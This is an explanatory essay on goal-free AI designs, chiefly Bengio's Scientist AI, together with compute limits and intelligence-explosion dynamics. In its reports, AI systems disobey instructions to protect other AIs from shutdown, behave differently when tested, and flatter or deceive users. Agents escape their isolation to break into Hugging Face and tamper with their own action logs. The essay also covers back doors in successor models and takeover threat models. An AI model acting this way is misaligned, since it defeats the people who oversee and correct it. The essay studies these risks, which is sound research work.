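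Other goals can come from stories too. Marks and colleagues started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4 with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and the model apparently used them as a plausible secret for an AI character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that an assistant inherits its values from fragments of many speakers and ends up with some that nobody intended.

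A chat program that is only playing a character can still do real harm. If it can use email or a bank account and, while playing a swindler, tricks someone into sending money, that person has still lost the money. Shanahan and colleagues judge that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a real person facing a severe threat.

Cohen and Hutter have a partial reply. A person who writes a story about a superintelligence conquering the world does not know how to do it, so a faithful imitation of the story would describe the conquest in outline, without a workable plan. They accept that users can set up such a story deliberately, as happened with ChaosGPT, a program whose user gave it the aim of destroying humanity. Under their argument, an imitated superintelligence is limited to what human authors know. The same limit offers no protection against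 an imitated fraudster, because human authors know plenty about fraud. A model can also draw on the knowledge of far more people than any one criminal could.

The character's idea of itself may also be unstable. Shanahan and colleagues ask what a chat program playing such a part would try to preserve. It might be the computers it runs on, the process that serves all current users, this one conversation, or a saved copy that somebody could restart later. The answer could change during the conversation, which would make a long effort at self-preservation harder to sustain than the chess robot's.

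porby does not claim that goal agnosticism prevents misuse, and says people should treat the core abilities of a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons. In replies to readers, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of it to misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues try to avoid imitated drives by training their predictor to explain what people write instead of continuing it.

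### Assistants are no longer pure predictors

Developers make the AI assistants that people use in 2026 by training a base model further, including with reinforcement learning, so the arguments above apply to these assistants only in part. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities keeps each agent close to that purely predictive model, but they argue that it does not do so reliably.

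Researchers disagree about how much a language model still works as a predictor after further training. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that this training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and that the model still works largely by predicting what this character would write. Outside the usual conversation format, the trained model often behaves like a base model. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated the sentence as part of a programming file and continued with the file's formatting data instead of writing a poem.

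A coin-flip test gave a different result. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability than the other on average, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

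The base model's result is what one would expect from a predictor with no goal, since the outcome of a coin flip does not depend on which task follows. The trained model had acquired a preference that affected even text it wrote in somebody else's voice. The Assistant's traits may have influenced how the model wrote the user's words, or the model may have preferences of its own that go beyond any character. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

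Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which summarizes this work, leaves open whether further training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text. It also raises the concern that longer and more intensive training will make models less like characters. Developers greatly expanded such training during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate that year, but they think it could in future.

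## Scientist AI, a predictor trained without reward for the effects of its answers

In the coin-flip test, only the model with further training favoured one outcome. Base models have a different weakness, which is that they imitate people who have goals. Scientist AI is designed to avoid both problems. Its central component is a predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its developers would train it to explain what people write rather than to continue it, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers.

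The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposed Scientist AI in 2025. That June he launched LawZero in Montreal with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. LawZero published an overview of the design in March 2026. In July, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) presented a formal argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

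In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio traced the hidden goals of current AI to two stages of training. In the first, models learn to imitate text and pick up human drives from it. In some experiments, AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Bengio finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, but people protect others like themselves. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards outputs for their effects, such as pleasing the user, which can teach a model to flatter or deceive.

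The overview by Fornasiere and colleagues recommends that developers make the system as intelligent as they can while restricting the other two components of agency, its affordances and its goal-directedness. The predictor can only output a number, and its training is meant to leave it with no preference between outcomes.

### How the data separate facts from claims

Much of what people write is false or self-interested. LawZero's first step, which it calls contextualization, turns each statement into a true one by recording who made it. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true claim that Ptolemy wrote it. Software would label each recorded statement as a communication act and add its author, place of publication and date.

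Only direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of programs that have been run take a separate factual form. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, counts as a communication act by default. A greeting such as "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that a certain person said it. Engineers could choose the form for a whole source at once, such as a database of checked proofs, instead of judging each sentence.

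Contextualization matters most when many people repeat the same mistake. If the internet fills up with posts claiming that the Earth is flat, a model that imitates text becomes more likely to repeat the claim. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If believers would write a million posts whatever the planet's shape, that ratio is 1 and the posts leave the odds unchanged, though they are still evidence about the people who wrote them.

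The factual form also lets users ask about the world. If a user asks in this form whether a medicine works, the predictor should return the probability that it does, whereas an ordinary language model returns what some person might say about it. Few verified facts exist about psychology or politics, so the network has to learn the form from subjects such as mathematics and then apply it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues assume it will succeed, but say that researchers must test this assumption.

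### The predictor and the explainer

The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating some initial probabilities on all the data. The initial probabilities, P₀, cover every possible account of how the world works and favour accounts with short descriptions. If Dₙ is a dataset of n records, the posterior probability of a statement y in a context x is

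Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly, because that would mean weighing every possible explanation of the data, so the network's answer, Q(y | x), is an approximation. The training objective, J, is zero when Q equals Pₙ for every question and positive otherwise. The network keeps no memory of earlier questions.

When the data leave two theories equally likely, the predictor averages their predictions. If one theory gives an event a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, the answer is 50%. A human scientist might want to run an experiment to find out which theory is right. Fornasiere and colleagues' predictor has no such drive, so it lacks the usual reason to acquire laboratories or computers.

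A second learned component, the explainer, proposes hidden causes that might account for the data, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose a user asks whether a bridge will close next month, and the explainer suggests that inspectors may have found cracks. The predictor gives this a probability of 30%. It gives closure a probability of 80% if inspectors have found cracks and 10% if they have not. The combined answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. If the network's direct answer was 50%, its probabilities are inconsistent, and training penalises this. Current language models have no such training. According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), earlier studies found that these models' probability judgments break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

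When someone in the data makes a claim, the explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible reasons they made it. For example, a website might recommend a medicine because the medicine works, or because the website's owner sells it. The predictor therefore has to estimate whether claims are true, even in subjects where nobody has verified anything.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the explainer does not have to be neutral, because the predictor judges its arguments, including any that are misleading or self-serving. They compare this to results in computer science where a limited but trustworthy verifier makes good use of advice from a powerful but untrusted prover. However, a verifier can check each step of a mathematical proof with certainty, while the predictor only estimates. If the predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the bridge calculation would give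 the same answer whichever causes the explainer chose. With imperfect probabilities, a biased choice of causes could shift the result.

### The guardrail and the code around the predictor

The predictor's answers go to a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the network and controls whether its answers go out. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail, in which the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm, H, if the answer goes out and if it does not.

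The guardrail compares the two estimates as log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold α or more. If α is 1, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because the log-odds rise by about 2.3. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.12%, which adds only about 0.18.

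People choose the threshold and describe the harm in ordinary language. If the description is ambiguous, the predictor is supposed to account for each reading, so that a dangerous one raises the estimated risk. Bengio and colleagues admit that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because it affects only the filter and is not an objective the network is trained to maximise.

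The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in a medical emergency. Small increases in risk can add up across answers. If 38 answers each added 0.18 to the log-odds of harm and nothing offset them, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 48%, even though every answer had passed the check. The safety argument therefore also requires that the guardrail keep total risk acceptable over a whole period of use, even when the predictor's probabilities match the posterior. Designers would have to check or assume this for each kind of harm.

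The scaffold also carries out any actions, such as searching a database or running a program. Its rules for doing so must be explicit so that people can audit them. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its training may reward better predictions but not effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent even if the predictor is not.

### Consequence invariance

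A training process is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises or selects a predictor for what its answers would cause. This rule covers the objective, every adjustment to the network and the choice between saved versions. It rules out reinforcement learning based on users' approval, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the one that proves most accurate, even though rewarding accuracy sounds harmless.

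Rewarding the predictor for future accuracy would give it an incentive to choose early outputs that help its later ones, as porby described. In an extreme example Bengio gave in his 80,000 Hours interview, the predictor tells a lie that leads people to kill each other, which makes the world much easier to predict. Scientist AI is instead trained only on a fixed set of past data.

The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on this ability. If developers later observe what an answer caused, they may add the observation to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it, but they may not use it to reward the old one. A company that trained several predictors correctly and then kept the one its customers liked best would break this rule.

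The formal definition relies on symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every initial probability. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. The objective is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every such σ, and the training updates must treat Q and σQ alike in the same way. If training really did favour one of two equally probable futures, swapping them would change the result. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry.

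In one example, a marker moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. The predictor announces the chance that the next step will be to the right, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by announcing 75% when the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% when it is to the right, and all its predictions would be accurate. But the example is symmetrical between left and right, so an invariant predictor that announces 75% at +3 must announce 25% at −3, and therefore cannot push the marker towards +5 from both places.

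The predictor can still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore covers only goals that some symmetry would change into a different outcome, and it is unclear how many such symmetries the real world has. Bengio and colleagues call invariant training a strong requirement that is difficult to test from a system's outputs. They also have not settled exactly how the formal definition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

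### The safety bound

Training starts from a random network and moves towards the posterior. Neither has coherent goals, but training could produce a dangerous network on the way. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if releasing its answers through its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. They consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or a few very large ones, since the predictor would have to keep underestimating the danger for its answers to get past the guardrail.

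They group predictors by loss, the value of J, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. Their main theorem is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any loss level before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share at any level. After training, the share at each level is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is the average of these shares over all levels, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

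Suppose, for illustration, that R_shell is 10⁻⁹. If C_bad is 10³, the probability is at most 10⁻⁶. If C_bad is 10⁹, the bound is 1, which offers no protection because no probability can exceed 1. Nobody has measured either term. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, but they argue that both are small.

The argument about R_shell is that harmful coordination is rare among random networks. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrates this with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives a similar example of a mental health chatbot. For 100 users to be harmed gradually, its guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages for each user. If 1% of predictors at a given loss level make each error,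 and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for a neural network, because one mistaken pattern can cause thousands of errors. A network that treated all friendly messages as safe might misjudge all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues describe their figure as illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. They also point out that errors spread over many answers tend to raise a predictor's loss. But R_shell is the worst share at any loss level, so the calculation still includes a dangerous predictor with a higher loss.

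Rarity alone is also not enough. Programs learn to win at Go, despite odds of 10⁻²⁰⁰ for random play, because their training rewards winning. The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training never rewards harm or anything else that happens after an answer is given. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if a feature that reduces the loss also tended to make predictors dangerous. One such feature might be a planner that arose inside the network because planning helped it predict.

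A more detailed version of the bound shows how the argument could fail. At a given loss level, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most

exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of separate ways in which predictors at that level can differ, and Ψ measures how strongly this variety makes harmful patterns rare. N is the number of error patterns that would allow the harm. K measures how well the features that guide training happen to pick out dangerous predictors, and K_μ allows for a bias in the initial networks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that d is one million, Ψ is 0.0001 and the three positive terms add up to 20. The bound is then e⁻⁸⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. If Ψ were five times smaller, the bound would be e⁰ = 1. Bengio and colleagues warn that Ψ could become very small if networks can change in harmful ways with little effect on the loss.

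Researchers could test the argument by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Sampling networks at random would reveal little about low loss levels, because random networks almost never predict well. Researchers could also check whether they can use the signals that guide training to predict which networks are dangerous. If they can, that would suggest C_bad is high.

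### Self-fulfilling predictions

Some predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose people trust an AI so much that they vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win. Either prediction would be accurate, so a predictor trained only for accuracy could decide the election.

LawZero's reply is to ask about each possible announcement separately. "Who will win?" may have two accurate answers, but "If the system announced a 90% chance for candidate A, how likely would A be to win?" has only one. An announcement q is consistent if

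q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where "do" means that the announcement is treated as an action from outside, and not as evidence about the world. Suppose that A has a 90% chance of winning after any announcement above 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. Both 90% and 10% are consistent. The scaffold chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm or, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, the one that commits least about the future. For other questions no announcement is consistent, because a forecast of trouble leads people to prevent it. The scaffold can then release the number that comes closest.

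This moves the choice from the network, where it could hide a goal, to code that people can inspect. Somebody still has to write the rule, and in a close election the rule could determine who wins. The method also needs accurate answers about announcements that the system never makes, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

### Beliefs that the system cannot put into words

A network may contain information that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", the subject of a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Developers cannot simply train a network to report its beliefs, because they have no record of those beliefs.

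Scientist AI represents hidden causes as statements in ordinary language, so people can read them and ask about them. These statements also affect the final probability, which makes it harder for the system to give a plausible explanation while relying on something else. Bengio argues that the system may answer "unknown" to questions it has the information to settle, but that its confident answers become trustworthy with enough data and computing power. This could be enough for a guardrail, since people can treat uncertainty about harm as a reason to withhold an answer.

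Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio rephrases them as statements about probability. The question of whether a chemical will injure somebody next year becomes the statement "the posterior probability of an injury is below 1%". That statement is either true or false once the data are fixed, and the system can in principle work out which.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have solved the whole problem. The network could still contain a process that pursues goals but never appears in the network's explanations. They reply that such a process could do serious harm only by making many coordinated errors on the guardrail's questions, and that the safety bound covers such errors. This reply is therefore only as strong as the argument that R_shell and C_bad are small.

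When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, he named the risk that words in the hidden causes would drift from their normal meanings. For example, "harmful" might come to mean "what people call harmful", and the predictor would again be imitating people, with its answers labelled as facts. Bengio and colleagues expect the variety of the data to prevent this, because a changed meaning would have to fit every translation, contradiction and measurement that involves the word. They suggest testing for drift with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

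### Classifications and moves

One objection to Fornasiere and colleagues' contrast between a chess engine and a classifier is that a developer could train a network to classify chess moves by quality, and anyone could then play the highest-rated move. The network would be the same whether people called its outputs "classifications" or "moves". If predictors and agents differ only in label, the difference cannot make anyone safer.

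The best reply is that a predictor's outputs, unlike an agent's, depend only on what is true and not on how people will respond to them. Suppose a player always does the opposite of what the network advises. A network that only rates moves would still give the best move the highest rating, and the player would lose. A network that chose its advice to make the player win would recommend a bad move. Drexler's distinction between two kinds of adviser rests on the same point.

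The difference is therefore real, but a matter of degree. A model trained on a company's share price over several years, with constant feedback, is very likely to become an agent. Training on short tasks with a reward for each result creates less pressure to become one, and scoring each prediction against fixed data creates less still. The reply also applies only to the network. The network and a player who always follows its ratings together form a system that tries to win.

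### Whether the bound assumes its conclusion

An unsigned online note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that a 2025 result by Bengio and colleagues is circular. The result limits the probability of harm, provided that the true theory of the world is among the theories the system considers. To check this condition, people would have to know that the system's picture of the world was adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish.

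The 2026 argument for accuracy similarly requires that a correct theory be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues defend this condition by allowing theories to take the form of any computer program or description, which covers all known science. This makes it plausible that a correct theory is included, but it does not mean that a network trained on limited data will come close to it. The safety theorem has the same limit because it measures danger by the posterior's estimates of harm, not the harm that would actually occur. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the guardrail may miss it.

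The charge of circularity applies to the new theorem in another way, because the theorem assumes that training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors, which is most of what a sceptic would doubt. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, given this assumption, the rest of the proof is algebra. The theorem is still useful because it replaces a vague question about hidden goals with two quantities that researchers can investigate separately.

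A weaker result does not require that condition or involve C_bad. If training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior, and a guardrail based on the posterior would keep total risk within the limit, then the system eventually becomes safe. The result does not cover how long this takes or the risk of using the predictor before then.

### What the argument leaves out, and how LawZero plans to test it

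LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It addresses one danger, that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. The paper also sets aside attempts to trick the system with hostile questions, datasets designed to produce a harmful posterior, and groups of interacting predictors.

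The Scientist AI design does not address misuse, which is a large omission. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, partly because he now sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system. They suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse questions about what agents would do, since asking how an expert chemist would make a drug is a way of asking for the recipe.

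The design is also incomplete. The July paper lists what contextualization must achieve but does not give a finished method. Its guarantee requires developers to train the predictor from random parameters. Doing this at the scale of the leading models would cost far more than LawZero can afford. Bengio hopes that small demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay for a large one.

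He described two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would further train a larger existing model with the new objective and the rewritten data, and check whether deception declines as training continues. The second approach is cheaper and would produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantee would not apply. A good result would support the training method but would not test the theorem's assumptions about random networks.

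It has already proved difficult to measure whether LawZero's training makes a model less capable. LawZero found that most openly available models scored lower on benchmarks after even a little further training of any kind. Bengio suspects that the developers of these models had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. If so, a lower score after LawZero's training would not necessarily mean that the model had become less capable.

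*Latent Coherence*, from October 2026, tests whether frontier language models already have the consistency that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce. The models must infer a hidden cause from evidence in the prompt, as in the bridge example, and the test compares their direct answer with the one obtained by averaging over the possible causes. The results could provide a baseline for judging a Scientist AI predictor, which the paper does not test.

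## The case that systems without goals would slow the transition

The researchers behind Scientist AI do not expect it to hold research back. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, list three uses for it, the first of which is to help scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress". Other supporters of goal-free AI hope that it would slow the transition to superhuman AI. This could mean any of three things:

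- AI abilities would grow more slowly.
- No system would grow on its own initiative, however fast abilities grew overall.
- People would have more warning of dangerous AI and better defences against it.

Each of these can be true without the others. If a company's engineers spend all day asking AI tools for better ones, progress might be very fast even if no tool ever acts unasked. A legal limit on computing power would slow both agents and tools. A country with well-protected computers would be safer at any speed of progress.

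### Systems that start nothing by themselves

Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, a system that only answers requests has no reason to improve itself between them. It can still help improve AI, including its own successor, but someone has to request the work and provide the computers.

This makes it unlikely that a take-off would begin without the developer's knowledge. A company could also stop a take-off by no longer asking for improvements, as in Karnofsky's plan to end the process after a set number of rounds. An agent that needed more intelligence for its goal would have a reason to continue in secret or resist the pause. Goal-free design lets developers and governments slow AI development, but it does not slow it by itself.

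Developers cannot turn an agent into a goal-free system just by giving it a limited task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These were agents rather than pure predictors, so the incident is not evidence against goal-free designs.

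### AI that designs its successors

Unrequested actions could do the most lasting damage when AI systems build other AI systems. Speaking to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio pleaded with companies not to let an untrusted AI design the next generation, which he called a "crazy, dangerous bet".

An AI with hidden goals that writes its successor's code could add a back door, a concealed flaw that helps later versions escape human control. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that people might not find it, because the code and algorithms would be too complicated for them to understand or read in full. Testing the AI first would not show whether it was trustworthy, because the most advanced models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Having the AI monitor itself would not help either, because a deceptive model could approve its own work. Wiblin nevertheless expects companies to automate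 AI research fully and feel reassured when the AI monitors itself and reports no problems.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives a reason this could fail even without a hidden back door. He imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step may seem to work, but the company will look after the fern only if its leaders and shareholders happen to care about ferns.

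Bengio would rather use a predictor for AI research, one with no goals to pass on to the systems it helps design. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. They think people might need such an agent to defend themselves against a dangerous one. A predictor without goals would have no reason to hide a back door in the design. It could still make mistakes, and its successors could inherit them.

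Following Bengio's advice would delay the automation of AI research until a trustworthy system existed, but the advice gives no reason to go slowly after that. His main claims are that an honest predictor would not shape its successors for its own ends and would give people better defences. He told 80,000 Hours that companies could add such a predictor to their existing monitors fairly soon, and that the reduced risk would allow more time to develop a safe agent.

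### How far human choices limit speed

The argument is that goal-free AI would develop more slowly because people take time. If somebody has to request each improvement, study the result and decide what to do next, the process can go no faster than that person.

Suppose that AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people did. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

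1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If a project used to last 100 days and AI does 80 days of the work 100 times as fast, that part shrinks to 0.8 days. The other 20 days of human work remain, so the project takes 20.8 days and goes about 4.8 times as fast. If AI does 95 days of the work at that speed, the project takes 5.95 days and goes about 16.8 times as fast. Making the AI even faster adds little, because even if its work took no time, the project would go only 5 times as fast in the first case and 20 times in the second.

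This formula assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes instead that more of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For example, researchers might run many more experiments instead of thinking longer about which ones to run. With unlimited AI labour, the same number of people could then produce at most

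(1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times as much research as they could without AI, where σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, this is 1/(1 − p), the same limit as before. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61, which raises the limit from 5 to about 62 when p is 80%, and from 20 to more than 2,000 when p is 95%. AI progress would speed up by less than this, because researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas become harder to find. Even so, human steps could be a much weaker brake than the simple formula suggests.

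The human share of the work is already falling. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the simple formula would give a total speed-up of only 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be larger, since AI also assists with much of the remaining work.

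Faster coding speeds up AI development by less than the gain in coding speed, because writing code is only part of the work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, and that its AI, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company adopts. *When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic essay that Fortune was reporting on, classes coding as engineering and treats research as a separate kind of work. If coding had taken up half of everyone's time, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole process about 1.8 times as fast.

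Making staff faster also speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would be twice as fast if staff worked about five times as fast. Redwood Research interprets Anthropic's own estimate of the required speed-up as about 40 times. If Anthropic is right, AI would have to help its staff far more than it did in early 2026 to double the pace of progress.

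A system that waits for requests can still leave people very little of the work, because one request may cover an hour of research or a month of it. Suppose AI needs an hour for each round of improvements and a person needs 24 hours to review one. Ten rounds take 250 hours if the person reviews every round, but only 34 if the person reviews just the last one. Competing companies therefore have a reason to review less often. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough and AI's efficiency grows fast enough.

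Drexler thinks that human oversight need not slow basic AI research much. In his model of AI services, people can guide and monitor the research from outside while automated systems carry it out at full speed. Oversight would take more time in applications such as medicine, where laws and ethical rules usually require it. Drexler claims that no single system needs to grow on its own initiative, but he does not claim that AI would improve more slowly as a result.

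### Warning, and defences that come before agents

Goal-free systems could give people better warning because their test results would be more reliable. A predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to hide its abilities, as an agent might if it expected people to restrict it. Drexler also expects each advanced system to follow similar but simpler ones, so that small failures usually come before large ones.

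These warnings may not reach anyone outside the company. As Chan and colleagues point out, developers use their new systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research before outsiders noticed. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report measures such as AI's share of research contributions. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies.

The argument about defences is mainly Drexler's. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligent agent could take over the world using "superpowers" such as hacking or strategic planning, which he defined as abilities that substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Drexler points out that whether an agent has superpowers therefore depends on what everyone else can do. If people already have superintelligent services for planning and security, an agent that is merely superintelligent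 has no superpowers.

Suppose a new agent finds software flaws 1,000 times as fast as human experts. Human experts alone would have little chance of defending against it. But if they had already spent two years using services that work 500 times as fast as they do, they could have found and repaired most of the flaws before the agent existed.

Drexler outlines how people might use such a head start. Some AI services would invent attacks, others would design defences, and the two would compete in simulations that favour the attackers. People would then set up the best defences in advance, with far more resources than they would probably need. Security services would watch for dangerous physical equipment and block any threats. They could respond to an attack within moments, while people took their time over strategy.

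This plan works only if the services arrive before the agents and people use the services for defence. Drexler acknowledges that the same services could build a superintelligent agent for somebody who wanted one. He also accepts that automated research could put the leading developer far ahead of its nearest rival. That developer would have superpowers in Bostrom's sense, even if none of its systems had goals. The plan also requires surveillance good enough to detect any serious physical threat, which raises political questions that Drexler leaves open.

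Some defences also take longer to build than the weapons they protect against. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could keep pace in cybersecurity, where both are mostly digital. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Legal and physical safeguards can also take years to establish, and a two-year head start is not enough for a defence that takes five years to build. Better defences may therefore depend on slower growth, which goal-free design does not guarantee.

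### Aguirre's plan to build tools and limit computing power

Aguirre wants governments to slow AI development by law. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He would ban this combination, at least until people understand how to control it, and have companies build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three properties. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that answers questions on every subject can be general and intelligent but passive.

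Some of these tools have goals. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, chooses its moves to win. Aguirre counts it as a tool because it is narrow and easy to control.

The plan relies mainly on limits on computing power. Developers would report the computation used for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total or ran at more than 10¹⁸ per second. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total or run at more than 10²⁰ per second. When Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, no existing system had used 10²⁷ operations. The speed limit is very roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

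Chips could help to enforce these limits, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Aguirre suggests that each chip should connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of any cluster. Chips could also be designed to need regular permission from a regulator to keep running. To check a chip's location, the regulator could send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres.

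Developers of a system that was highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault, and some could face criminal charges. If they could show that the system was weak, narrow or passive, only ordinary liability would apply. Over time, regulators would introduce licences. Developers of the weakest systems covered would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable would have to give numerical safety guarantees before they began work. To keep countries from racing, at least the United States and China would have to decide against building superintelligence, and then make an agreement that other countries could join.

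Aguirre argues that limits on computing would slow growth, and that a ban on AI that can improve itself autonomously would stop systems from growing without human direction. He says the extra time would let people use AI tools to build defences, such as software with mathematical proofs of its security. He accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer to find.

The slower growth in this plan comes from the limits on computing, which would affect AI with or without goals. Chan and colleagues discuss similar measures, including a limit on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period, without requiring any particular design. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by holding back every company except a favoured one. Goal-free design could still make the limits easier to enforce, since a system without goals would have no reason of its own to evade them.

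Aguirre expects the limits to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, after five years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what originally required almost 10²⁹. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the limit.

AI tools could further weaken the computing limits. A system that only searched for better algorithms would be narrow and could run only on request, so it would probably qualify for ordinary liability. Companies could then use the algorithms it found to build more capable AI without exceeding the limits.

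## Whether AI research can accelerate itself without any goal-directed system

A company that wants better AI, for reasons such as profit or competition, can ask an AI tool for better algorithms, use them to build a better tool, and ask again, even if the tool has no motive to improve itself. Drexler thinks automating research in this way is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. If he is right, goal-free design affects who directs a fast transition but not its speed.

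### Automating research one task at a time

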